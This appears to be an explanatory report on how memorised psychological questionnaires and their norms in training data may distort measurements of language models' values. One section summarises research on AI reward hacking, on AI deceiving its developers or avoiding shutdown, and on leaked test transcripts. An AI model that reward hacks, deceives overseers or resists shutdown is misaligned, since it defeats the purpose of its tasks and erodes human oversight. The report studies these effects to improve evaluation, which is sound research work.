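# Memorized questionnaires and training-data contamination in measuring the values of language models

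## The questionnaires and how they reach a model's training data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text. Their writing often expresses judgements about what matters or what is wrong. To measure these judgements, researchers have mostly borrowed tools from psychology and survey research. They give a model a questionnaire written for people, record its answers, and score them as they would a person's. The method is cheap, and it lets researchers compare a model's scores with decades of human data.

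The questionnaires, their scoring rules and their typical results are public on the web, where developers also collect training text. *Contamination* means that a model's training data includes a questionnaire or text about it. Whether contamination changes the model's answers is a separate and harder question.

In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, an *instrument* is a published questionnaire with fixed questions, answer options and scoring rules. Each question or statement in it is an *item*. Several items together measure a *construct*, which is a value, trait or moral concern that nobody can observe directly. The *scoring key* is the set of rules for turning answers into construct scores, and *norms* are published figures on how groups of people answered.

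### Five instruments

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) measures ten values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) defines each value by the goal it expresses. Power is control over people and resources, achievement is personal success by social standards, and hedonism is pleasure for oneself. Stimulation is excitement and novelty, and self-direction is independent thought and action. Benevolence is concern for the people one deals with often, and universalism is concern for all people and for nature. The other three values are conformity, tradition and security.

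The values form a circle. A person can pursue neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, in the same action, but values on opposite sides, such as power and universalism, conflict. So psychologists usually care less about how highly someone rates power than about how they rate it relative to their other values.

Each of the 40 items is a short portrait of somebody who holds one of the values. An item for power in R Documentation's *Portrait Value Questionnaire*, a help page for a statistics package, begins "It is important to him to be rich". Respondents rate how well the portrait fits them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Schwartz explains that the format depends on people being able to recognise their values in someone else, even if they have never put those values into words.

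The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ; Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) covers moral judgement and scores five concerns, or "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty to the in-group, respect for authority, and purity. Respondents answer every item on a scale from 0 to 5. In the first half, they rate how relevant a consideration is to their moral thinking, such as whether someone was cruel. In the second half, they rate their agreement with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue". Each foundation has six items, so its score runs from 0 to 30. Two further items, including one about whether someone was good at math, are unscored and are used only to detect inattentive respondents.

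The Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) measures five personality traits, which are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Respondents rate 44 short phrases that complete the sentence "I see myself as someone who...", from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Although the inventory doesn't measure values, this report includes it because some of the best experiments on contamination used personality inventories.

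People who study the politics of chatbots have often used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz. It consists of 62 one-sentence propositions on topics from the economy to religion and sex, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow*). Respondents choose among four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places them on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Critics have faulted the test for possible biases and a lack of theoretical grounding. Röttger and colleagues still chose it because so many others had used it.

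The World Values Survey, by contrast, is a survey of whole populations. Its seventh wave comprised 64 surveys between 2017 and 2022, with more than 80,000 respondents, according to IHSN, a network that catalogues household surveys. The answer formats vary by question. Respondents rate the importance of family or politics on a four-point scale, pick up to five qualities that children should learn from a list of eleven, and rate their sense of control over their lives from 1 to 10. Interviewers are instructed to read every question exactly as written and to explain that no answer is right or wrong.

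### From answers to scores

Two items from the BFI's extraversion scale show how scoring works. Agreeing with "Is talkative" raises the extraversion score. "Is reserved" is *reverse-keyed*, which means that agreeing with it lowers the score. Suppose a respondent answers 4 (agree a little) to the first and 2 (disagree a little) to the second. Because the scale runs from 1 to 5, the scorer subtracts the reverse-keyed answer from 6, which turns the 2 into a 4. The two items then average 4, a fairly extraverted result. A scorer who forgot the reversal would get 3, the midpoint of the scale, and would miss the extraversion.

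The full scale has eight such items, three of them reverse-keyed, according to the key in a university handout, *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*. Some researchers average the items and others add them up, which changes the units but not how people rank.

Reverse-keying reduces the distortion from respondents who agree with everything. A respondent who marks 5 on all eight extraversion items gets (5 × 5 + 3 × 1) / 8 = 3.5, not far above the midpoint. The MFQ has no reverse-keyed items, so someone with the same habit scores 30 out of 30 on every foundation. The PVQ-40 has the same weakness, since every portrait describes a person who holds the value in question, but comparing each value with the others removes much of the problem. A language model that tends to agree whatever the content would therefore look intensely moral on the MFQ but balanced on a questionnaire with reverse-keyed items.

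### How a model takes the test

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model processes huge numbers of web pages, books, papers and code files, and at each point predicts the next token, usually a word or part of a word. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After trillions of words, the model can reproduce grammar, facts and opinions, along with the exact wording of some passages, especially those that recur in the data.

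*Instruction tuning* follows pretraining. Developers train the model to behave as an assistant, using requests paired with good responses, and commonly also reward the responses that human or automated raters prefer. Text about a questionnaire could enter the training data at either stage, though the web text used in pretraining is the obvious route. Text that appeared after the *training cutoff*, the date when developers stopped adding training data, cannot have entered.

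Early studies had to work out what it would mean for a language model to fill in a questionnaire. *AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) used BERT-type models, an older design that does not hold conversations, in versions that could classify whether one piece of text follows from another. The researchers presented each item with its possible answers and took the model's probability for each answer as the strength of that response. They then applied the questionnaire's standard scoring rules. People in this field call the resulting set of construct scores a model's "value profile".

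On a 57-item successor to the PVQ-40, most of the models scored low on most values, although DeBERTa scored high on achievement. On the MFQ, the models put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity than the average politically moderate American does. Pellert and colleagues theorized that a model gets such a profile by absorbing the values and beliefs of the many people who wrote its training text, though they called the traits metaphorical. But the people who write on the web include psychologists writing about these questionnaires, and one cannot separate their contribution from everyone else's by looking at a score alone.

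Models that generate text can be tested more directly. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the MFQ to several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM. Each prompt contained a description of the task, the permitted ratings, an example with a rating already filled in, and one item. They gave each model every item 50 times, starting afresh each time so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and varied the example rating so that it would not bias the result. They then scored the most frequent answer to each item with the official key. To compare a model with a group of people, they added up the absolute differences between their scores on the five foundations. By that measure, most of the models were closest to conservative respondents. The exception, a GPT-3 version that the researchers believed OpenAI had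 trained on human feedback, was closest to moderate South Koreans.

Instruction tuning made questionnaires harder to use, because many assistants decline to pick an option. Röttger and colleagues found that 10 of 12 earlier studies with the Political Compass Test had added wording to make the model choose. When they tested ten models without such wording, four of them, including three versions of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, never gave a usable answer. The most compliant, a small model from the French company Mistral, gave one for 75.8% of the propositions. In 95% of the 100 unusable responses the researchers read, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. The study tested models from January 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, a chat model's value profile can reflect what it picks when told that it must choose.

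### What the web holds about each instrument

The questionnaire items themselves are the most basic kind of text. The repository that Schwartz maintains offers the PVQ-40 in 36 authorised language versions. GESIS, a German social science institute, publishes the 21 portraits of a shorter version on its website. Teaching adds more copies, such as the World Values Survey master questionnaire on one university's course site and the BFI handout. Permission is seldom an obstacle. The University of Salford's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* page, for example, lists no copyright restrictions on the inventory. Research on language models also adds copies. Röttger and colleagues, for instance, reprint all 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test in an appendix.

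Scoring keys often appear beside the items. The key in the Big Five Inventory (BFI) handout is five lines of plain text, one for each trait, listing the item numbers in order with an "R" after each reverse-keyed one. Text like that goes into a training corpus intact. The key for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) is a grid in which the respondent copies answers into columns, and converting the document to plain text can separate the names of the foundations from the item numbers. A model therefore can't always learn easily from a public key.

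Norms are just as easy to find. The MFQ form of Graham, Haidt and Nosek gives the average scores of politically moderate Americans: 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity. R Documentation describes a public dataset of 151 American adults' answers to the PVQ-40. National surveys have norms on a much larger scale. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, which merges the World Values Survey with its European counterpart, comes with documentation of the questionnaires and the results by country. The Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* page mentions more than 4,000 publications that draw on the survey, any of which may restate its findings in prose.

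Other material explains what a high score means, such as the table of definitions in the PVQ repository. The MFQ form is more specific. It includes a note that liberals generally score a bit higher than moderates on care and fairness and much lower on the other three foundations, while conservatives generally show the opposite pattern. Someone could use that note to fill in a plausible liberal answer sheet without having seen a liberal's answers.

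The newest kind of text reports how earlier AI models answered. Abdulhai and colleagues published the MFQ scores of GPT-3 and PaLM next to those of human groups, and Pellert and colleagues released the answer distributions of all their models. These results are in effect norms for language models, and later models can be trained on them. Each new evaluation adds more, so a model with a recent training cutoff may have been trained on far more of this material than the models in the first studies could have been.

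Researchers usually argue that if a questionnaire is publicly available, a model has probably been exposed to it. This does not prove that a given page went into a given model, because developers of the leading commercial models do not publish their training data and they filter out a great deal of web text. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models, partly by checking whether the models could reproduce items. They found stronger signs of contamination for the PVQ-40 and the BFI-44 than for the MFQ and a short inventory of "dark" personality traits. They think this is probably because the first two are more widely available online and appear more often in research on language models. That is a reasonable inference from what is on the web and how models respond, but it is not based on a count of questionnaire items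 in a training corpus.

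## What contamination means when a question has no correct answer

Contamination raises scores on ability tests, such as sets of maths problems. A model trained on the problems and their solutions can give right answers that it could not have worked out, so people overestimate what it can do.

Even then, the higher score may not matter much for comparing models. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested separately whether contamination raises scores and whether it changes how models rank. They compared 47 public models' answers to 3,691 questions from four well-known tests with the same models' answers to paraphrases of those questions. A model that memorised the published questions should do better on them than on the paraphrases. The rankings from the two versions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997,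 and no model moved more than three places.

The method could detect contamination. Xiao and Cheng also had data on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, and one of these fell 17 places on a school maths test when paraphrases replaced the original questions. The stable ranking among the public models therefore suggests that they had memorised the tests to a similar degree, which raised their scores by similar amounts.

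A values questionnaire has no correct answers. Someone who rates the portrait "It is important to him to be rich" 5 has not done better than someone who rates it 2. A leaked copy of the PVQ-40 therefore contains no answer key for a model to learn.

Researchers use the answers to these 40 portraits to estimate how a respondent would answer many other questions about the same values, and ideally how the respondent would act. Contamination makes these estimates less accurate if a model answers the published items differently from how it would answer the other questions.

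For example, a model might repeat a rating that appeared next to an item in its training text, such as a national average. Its power score could then be too high or too low, and nobody could tell in advance which. A model that has learned the scoring key could also answer the items of a scale too consistently, without having any stable value behind its answers. Psychologists treat such consistency as a sign that the items measure one thing. And if several models learned the same published profile, they would look more alike than they are.

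Contamination can distort results even if it leaves the ranking of models unchanged. Suppose it raised every model's universalism score by one point. The models would stay in the same order, but any comparison with people would be off by a point because the human scores did not move. If only universalism shifted, its score would also be too high relative to each model's other values.

### The argument against familiar questionnaires

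Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, raised the problem early. They gave GPT-3 a personality inventory and a 21-item version of Schwartz's portraits, and warned that its answers might be artefacts of training, since the training data plausibly included both. They also suggested that GPT-3 might have learned from the scientific literature what profile psychologists expect. They called this *demand characteristics*, a term for cues from which participants can infer what an experimenter hopes to find.

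Their results show how hard this is to judge. When they gave GPT-3 one item at a time, it rated nearly everything as important, with averages on the six-point scale from 4.5 for conformity to 5.95 for benevolence. When each prompt also included the earlier items and GPT-3's answers to them, conformity fell to 2.2 and tradition to 2.7, while universalism and self-direction were about 5.4. That profile fits Schwartz's theory much better, because it no longer combines strong tradition with strong self-direction. GPT-3 could have learned the pattern from psychologists writing about the theory or from ordinary writers whose values follow it. It could also simply have stayed consistent with the answers already in the prompt.

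Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) complained more broadly in *Machine Psychology* that many researchers give models published psychology tests without changing the wording or the order of the tasks, so the models may "simply reproduce known token patterns". They recommended keeping a test's structure but changing its wording, characters, order and actions. Miotto and colleagues had also proposed unpublished or rephrased items, though they considered it a major drawback that nobody has validated such a questionnaire, meaning checked that it measures what it is supposed to.

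Spelled out, the argument against familiar questionnaires has four premises:

1. The instrument, or text about it, was in the model's training data.
2. The model retained something from that text.
3. What the model retained changes its answers.
4. The changed answers differ from those the model would give to equivalent items it had never seen.

A model could know every item of the PVQ-40 and still answer exactly as it would have without that knowledge. Showing that a model knows a questionnaire is therefore not enough to conclude that its scores are invalid.

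### Exposure and memory

There is good but circumstantial evidence that models saw these questionnaires in training, and more direct evidence that they remember them. Han and colleagues showed that many models can fill in a missing key word, say which construct an item measures and, when told to aim for a particular score, pick the answer that produces it.

None of these abilities shows that contamination has affected an ordinary value profile. Naming the construct may not require memory, because a reader who has never heard of Schwartz can see that a portrait about being rich concerns wealth and status. Hitting a target score shows that a model can produce a certain result when instructed, not that it aims for any particular result when nobody has asked it to. Most people could fake extraversion on a personality test, yet psychologists do not conclude that everyone who scores as extraverted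 is faking. Han and colleagues left the effect of contamination on evaluation results to future work.

### Does remembered text change the answers?

The cleanest test would be to train two copies of a model on the same data, add a questionnaire and the literature about it to the training data of only one, and compare their scores on that questionnaire. The closest experiments used documents about how AI systems behave instead.

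In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task in a way that defeats its purpose. They had a model write two large collections of fictional documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. In one collection Claude constantly reward hacks, and in the other it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour but included no demonstrations of it. The researchers then continued training several pretrained models on one collection or the other.

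In the largest model, the documents about a reward-hacking Claude raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the opposite documents lowered it to 3.5%. A separate model, Haiku, changed in much the same way. But one of the other models did not reward hack more after training on the first collection, and another did not reward hack less after training on the second. Further training of the kind that developers give their assistants removed the most harmful effects and weakened the rest.

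Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went further and trained models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. The models differed in the amount and kind of text about AI they were trained on. The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios in which an AI system had to choose between a well-behaved ("aligned") action and a harmful but tempting one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

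On scenarios that matched the added documents, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Each scenario had two options, so random choice would give 50%. The ordinary model may therefore have had little preference, but 9% is too far from 50% to be explained by a lack of preference.

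These experiments make it plausible that a model can learn how an AI behaves from text about AI and then behave accordingly. But they are weaker evidence about questionnaires than the headline numbers make them seem, partly because they used so much text. Tice and colleagues used an average of about 2,800 documents for each scenario and direction, and these made up about 1% of all the training text. Hu and colleagues concentrated their documents at the end of pretraining and named the large volume of text as a key limitation.

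Documents about whether an AI deceives its developers are also closer in content to a scenario about deceiving developers than to the question of whether a portrait of an ambitious person is "like me". Tice and colleagues gave their models a personality test, TRAIT, which has about 8,000 multiple-choice questions. Documents about well-behaved AI lowered the scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but the models differed minimally on the Big Five traits. The researchers concluded that their documents may have a fairly narrow effect on general personality.

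An effect in a pretrained model also doesn't necessarily survive in the assistant that people test. After instruction tuning and preference training, the model given documents about well-behaved AI still did better than the others. When the researchers also prompted the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the harmful action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model given documents about badly behaved AI now chose harmful actions less often than the ordinary one, reversing the earlier result. So even if a published profile influenced a pretrained model, its effect on the finished chatbot could shrink or change direction.

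Two later studies had different results. *Social Priors* (2026) comes closest to showing an effect on questionnaire scores. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model on documents describing the people who use AI assistants. Documents about well-meaning users raised the model's scores on scales labelled "Good" and "Safe", and documents about antisocial users lowered them. The model's stated beliefs shifted even when antisocial documents made up only 1% of the training text. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being a well-behaved AI. The documents were meant to keep a model later trained to reward hack from misbehaving in other ways. They did not prevent this, so a model can evidently take in a statement about AI without changing its behaviour to match.

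The premise is therefore plausible but unproven for values questionnaires. Text can change a model's answers, at least when it is plentiful and closely matches the questions. It is still unclear whether the existing text about the PVQ-40 or the MFQ is enough to do so.

### Does the change stop at familiar items?

Suppose some training text made a model care more about benevolence, and this showed in its ratings of the published portraits, its ratings of new ones and its treatment of users. The benevolence score would be accurate even though the text had changed the model's answers. The score misleads only if the change is limited to the published portraits or is larger for them. When a model answers a seen item differently from an equivalent unseen one, the *familiarity effect* is the part of the difference caused by having seen the item.

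The experiment by Tice and colleagues produced an example of each outcome. The researchers held back 1,503 scenarios, for which they created no documents. Documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate of harmful choices by 36 percentage points on the covered scenarios and by 34 points on the held-back ones. The model had changed on both sets, so a test of only the covered scenarios would have given a fair picture of it. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate by 6 points on the covered scenarios and not at all on the others. Here, the same test would have suggested a change that the model did not show elsewhere.

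The 6-point effect is small, the two sets of scenarios came from different sources, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind, so the result only hints at a familiarity effect. Still, the contrast shows why unseen items are necessary. With the covered scenarios alone, researchers can't distinguish a change in the model's general behaviour from a change in its answers to particular questions.

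Comparing a known item with a new one is not enough either, because a model that has seen neither version of a question may still answer them differently. Xiao and Cheng found this with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a passage. Models that nobody had deliberately contaminated scored about 21 points worse on the paraphrased questions than on the originals, because rewriting the endings had made the questions harder. To avoid reporting widespread contamination that wasn't there, Xiao and Cheng subtracted the gap they found in a clean model.

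The same correction works for values:

familiarity effect = (known item − new item, in an exposed model) − (known item − new item, in an unexposed model)

Suppose an exposed model rates a published portrait 5 and a newly written equivalent 4, a gap of 1. An unexposed model rates them 4.5 and 4.2, a gap of 0.3. The change in wording then accounts for 0.3 of the exposed model's gap, and familiarity accounts for the other 0.7. This assumes that the change in wording affects both models equally, which is easier to defend if the models are otherwise alike.

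However, unexposed models are hard to find. In Xiao and Cheng's dataset of 12 models and 11 ability tests, every model was recent enough to have seen the questions on nine of the tests. The problem is worse for values questionnaires, since the MFQ dates from 2008, years before the first large language models. A researcher who wants a model that has never seen it will probably have to train one on filtered data.

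### Published profiles of older models

A newer model trained on older models' published PVQ-40 profiles could learn to give similar answers, and a researcher who published its results would reinforce the pattern. Over several generations, models might converge on a standard AI profile on well-known questionnaires while still differing from one another on new ones.

Something similar happened with a safety test. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's testing, that early versions sometimes referred to a fictional chicken company, Jones Foods, as if it had really been involved in their training. The company came from an earlier experiment on Claude models. About 150,000 transcripts of that experiment had ended up in the pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fictional setting.

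The odd behaviour appeared mostly when a prompt used the experiment's distinctive formatting or asked about animal welfare. After small follow-up experiments, Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the transcripts had influenced the model more broadly. But it could no longer rely on tests based on that experiment for this model. It also began adding marker strings to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can filter them out.

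This looks much like a familiarity effect. A recognisable cue led the model to recall memorised material, while its behaviour elsewhere stayed about the same. A questionnaire item is also a recognisable cue, and it appears on the web in nearly the same words every time.

The main reason for doubt is that there is so little text. Suppose 1,000 papers report how models answer questionnaires, and each is 15,000 tokens long. Together they contain 15 million tokens, one millionth of a 15-trillion-token training corpus. The documents in the *Alignment Pretraining* experiment had a share 10,000 times as large. Hu and colleagues saw changes after only about 14 million tokens, but their models processed those tokens in one block at the end of training. Scattered papers would probably change a model's general character less, though they might still teach it the usual AI answer to one often-repeated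 item.

### Two objections

One objection is that all of a model's values come from text. If a model learned honesty from novels and news articles, nobody would call its honesty fake, so it seems arbitrary to discount what it learned from psychology papers.

The objection is right that the origin of an answer does not make it invalid. If papers about Schwartz's theory had made a model more benevolent in everything it does, then benevolence would be one of its values. But whether an answer reflects a value depends on how widely the training text affects the model's behavior. Text about honesty typically describes people being honest at work, in families and in court, and a model that learns from it may apply the lesson in many situations. A table of average PVQ-40 ratings can teach a model which number to give after a certain portrait and nothing else. An answer learned that way is a poor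 guide to the model's other answers, which is the fourth premise. The objection therefore refutes an argument based on exposure alone, but not the full argument.

The other objection is that people also take tests they already know, and psychologists still use questionnaires. Psychology students fill in the Big Five Inventory after a lecture on it, and job applicants look up personality tests before an interview.

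Familiarity with a questionnaire is not enough reason to discard a model's scores, but psychologists studying people have advantages that researchers studying models usually lack. In a sample of 1,000 adults, perhaps 50 know the scoring key. Their answers barely move the average, and the researcher can compare them with the other 950. A researcher who questions one model 1,000 times has 1,000 answers from a single respondent. If training distorted those answers, asking more times only gives a more precise estimate of the distorted average. People can also draw on their experience outside the test. Someone who has read about extraversion can still remember whether they enjoyed the last party, but it is unclear what a model could consult in the same way.

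### Hard cases

A model may recite a PVQ-40 item word for word but give the same rating to a newly written equivalent. The instrument was almost certainly in its training data, but there is no sign that remembering the item affects the model's answer, so the contamination looks harmless for measuring values. One matching pair is weak evidence, because two ratings on a six-point scale will often match by chance, but the same result over 40 pairs would be strong evidence against a familiarity effect.

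A familiarity effect of zero shows that contamination is not distorting the score, but the score may still misrepresent how the model behaves. The model might detect that both versions measure power and play down power each time because an assistant is supposed to be modest. Both answers would then be equally misleading, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

The reverse case is a model that cannot recite an item but answers the published version differently from the new one. The model may have learned from discussions of the item without memorizing its wording, so a recall test would miss the contamination. Or the two versions may differ slightly in meaning.

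An experiment with the trolley problem shows how hard these explanations are to separate. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) compared a version in which the model must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley with an equivalent about an airplane crash. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, chose to act in 63% of its responses about the trolley and 84% of those about the plane. Memory of the famous version could explain the gap, but so could the change from a trolley to a plane, since someone who had never heard of either dilemma might judge them differently.

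Comparing an original item with a new one can also fail to detect contamination if the new item has leaked. Xiao and Cheng examined models that other researchers had trained on the paraphrased questions. Relative to a clean model, these models did slightly worse on the originals than on the paraphrases, so the usual comparison did not flag them. Comparing the paraphrases with newly generated questions revealed the contamination, with a gap of 33 points. A reworded PVQ-40 published in an appendix will therefore count as unseen only for models whose training cutoff came before its publication.

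### What each mechanism predicts

What a model has learned about a questionnaire, or about questionnaires in general, could affect its answers in at least four ways. *Item recall* is reproducing an item's wording, and perhaps an answer that often appeared beside it. *Construct recognition* is inferring from an item's text what it measures. *Test recognition* is inferring that the questions come from a questionnaire or evaluation. Both kinds of recognition are possible with items the model has never seen, so neither proves contamination. Finally, a model may repeat norms it has memorized.

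Researchers can tell these mechanisms apart because each makes answers depend on something different. Rewording an item should change a model's answer if the model relies on remembered wording, but not if it relies on recognising the construct and the new version still reveals what the item measures. For example, replacing "be rich" with "have a lot of money" would disrupt the memory of the wording but leave the construct as obvious as before.

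A list of 40 portraits with a rating scale is easier to recognize as a test than a single question in the middle of a conversation about careers. But if a model's answers changed between the two settings, that would not show that test recognition caused the change, because a model that sees the whole list can also adjust its answers to fit its earlier ones, as GPT-3 may have done.

A model that relies on recalling norms should fail when the norms are too new to have been in its training data. Testing for this is informative only where public opinion has changed or the survey asked something new. Otherwise, the model could repeat the old figures and still be right.

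Several mechanisms may also operate at once, so a result that fits one of them does not rule out the others.

| Mechanism | What the model relies on | What should change the result | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item recall | Remembered wording, and any answer that appeared with it | Rewording the item | Asking the item alone in its original words |
| Construct recognition | Content that reveals which value the item measures | Removing the cues to the construct | Rewording that keeps those cues |
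| Test recognition | Signs of a questionnaire or evaluation | Asking items singly or disguising them | Rewording that keeps the questionnaire format |
| Recall of norms | Published figures on how groups answered | Using surveys conducted after the training cutoff, where the model should fail to match new results | Using other surveys whose results appeared before the cutoff |

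## How item recall is tested, and what the tests found

Researchers mainly test a model's memory of a questionnaire by asking it to recite an item or fill in a missing word. The most thorough study is by Han and colleagues, published in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. They tested 21 models from six families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama, and the Chinese families Qwen3 and GLM. The four questionnaires were the BFI-44, the PVQ-40, the MFQ and the Short Dark Triad (SD-3), which measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

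Each model did five tasks, three times each. In two, the model had to supply words missing from the prompt, so memory could help. In the other three, the prompt contained the whole item, and the model answered a question about its meaning or scoring.

### Supplying missing words

To test whether a model could reproduce an item, Han and colleagues gave it the name of the instrument and the item's number, and asked for the exact wording and nothing else. One way they scored the answers was by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the answer into the real item:

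average edit distance = average number of edits per item / average length of an item

A model that recites every item perfectly scores 0. The models averaged 1.92, so turning their answers into the correct items took, on average, nearly twice as many edits as the items had characters. But this average is a poor measure of memory because long answers inflate it. If a model responds to a 40-character item with a 200-character apology, at least 160 characters must be deleted, so its score for that item is at least 160 / 40 = 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the worst average, 8.51, and the researchers attribute the high figures for Claude and Llama largely to refusals.

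Their other measure leaves out refusals and scores how close the remaining answers are in meaning to the real items. For comparison, the researchers scored a published definition of each construct the same way. Someone who knew Schwartz's theory but had never seen the PVQ-40 could write something like these definitions, so a model needs to score higher than the definitions to show that it remembers the items.

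In the blanked-out word task, a psychology expert picked the most informative word in each item. The model saw the rest of the item, but not the name of the questionnaire, and had to supply the missing word. Its score is the share of words it got right.

An intelligent guess at a missing word would often be correct, although a word picked at random from a dictionary almost never would be. The PVQ-40's portrait of a man who wants to be rich continues with a sentence about money and expensive things, which makes "rich" easy to guess. The BFI contains much weaker clues, since hundreds of adjectives other than "reserved" could complete "I see myself as someone who is".

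### Answering questions about a visible item

Han and colleagues tested whether models could match items to constructs by giving them the instrument's name, a list of its constructs and one item. A random guess is right about one time in five on the BFI or the MFQ, one in ten on the PVQ-40 and one in three on the SD-3.

The score, called F1, combines precision and coverage. Precision is the share of the items a model assigned to a construct that belong to it. Coverage, which statisticians call recall, is the share of the construct's items that the model assigned to it.

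F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

Suppose a model labels ten BFI items as extraversion, including all eight that belong to the scale. Its precision is 0.8, its coverage is 1, and its F1 is 0.89. The researchers averaged F1 over the constructs, and a perfect average is 1.

In the option-scoring task, the model was given an item, its construct and the answer options, and had to give the number of points for each option. The prompt included a reminder to reverse the scores where necessary. For "is reserved" on the extraversion scale, the correct scores run from 5 for strong disagreement down to 1 for strong agreement. The measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's scores and the official ones.

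Random guessing on a five-point scale gives an average error of 1.60. If the official score is 1, a random guess is off by 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, an average of 2. For official scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, the average errors are 1.4, 1.2, 1.4 and 2. The mean of the five averages is 1.60.

The target-score task reverses option scoring. The model received an item, its construct and a target score, and had to choose the option that earns that score. The targets were the lowest, middle and highest scores, or 1, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale. Random answers miss these targets by an average of 2, 1.2 and 2 points, so the baseline error is 5.2 / 3 = 1.73. The PVQ-40 and the MFQ have six options, and the same calculation gives slightly higher baselines of 1.94 for option scoring and 2.17 for target scores.

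### The results

| Task | Measure | Baseline | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing an item | Similarity in meaning (higher is closer) | 0.32, from construct definitions | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Filling in the missing word | Share correct | Near 0 for random words, unknown for good guesses | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Matching item to construct | F1 (1 is perfect) | About 0.10 to 0.33 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
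| Matching option to score | Mean absolute error (0 is perfect) | 1.60 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Hitting a target score | Mean absolute error (0 is perfect) | 1.73 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The averages differ between instruments:

| Measure | BFI-44 | PVQ-40 | MFQ | SD-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of reproduced items | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Similarity of construct definitions | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
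| Missing words correct | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Matching item to construct (F1) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Option-scoring error | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Target-score error | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.41 |

Han and colleagues describe the contamination of the BFI-44 and the PVQ-40 as "strong". They suggest these two stand out because they have been more widely exposed, and they support this by comparing how often researchers had cited the main paper on each instrument. The counts were 12,560 for the BFI, 7,087 for the PVQ, 4,226 for the MFQ and 3,369 for the SD-3.

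Those counts are weak support, because the BFI figure is for a paper that introduced a ten-item version, and the models were asked about the 44-item version. Ranking the questionnaires by count also doesn't match the missing-word results, in which the models did far better on the PVQ-40 than on the BFI, and equally well on the BFI and the MFQ. Even with equal exposure, the PVQ-40's longer portraits, which often express the same idea twice, could explain its higher score.

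The prompt may partly explain why the models did poorly at scoring the MFQ. The MFQ has no reverse-keyed items, so a model only has to number the options in order. But the official scale starts at 0, and the researchers told the models that all scores are positive integers. A model that had memorized the official key could not reproduce it without breaking that instruction.

Larger models usually did better within OpenAI's families. On the BFI, GPT-5 nano supplied 25% of the missing words, GPT-5 mini 57% and the full GPT-5 84%. The researchers suggest that contamination grows with model size until scores reach their ceiling. But Qwen3's versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters supplied 49% and 55% of the PVQ-40's missing words, while the version with 235 billion supplied only 30%. Where size does help, bigger models may be guessing better as well as remembering more.

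### Which models clearly remember the items

The evidence of memorization is strongest for GPT-5 and the BFI. Han and colleagues had another language model rate each reproduced item from 1 (highly dissimilar to the original) to 6 (highly similar). GPT-5 refused 14% of the BFI requests, and its other answers averaged 5.74. Knowledge of personality theory is not enough to reproduce dozens of short phrases under the right numbers, so GPT-5's training data must have included the BFI, probably many times.

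Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably remembers much of the BFI too. It refused 71% of the BFI requests, but its remaining answers averaged 4.63. GLM-4.5 and GPT-5 mini scored slightly above 3, which corresponds to "slightly dissimilar". The other 17 models scored about 2 or lower.

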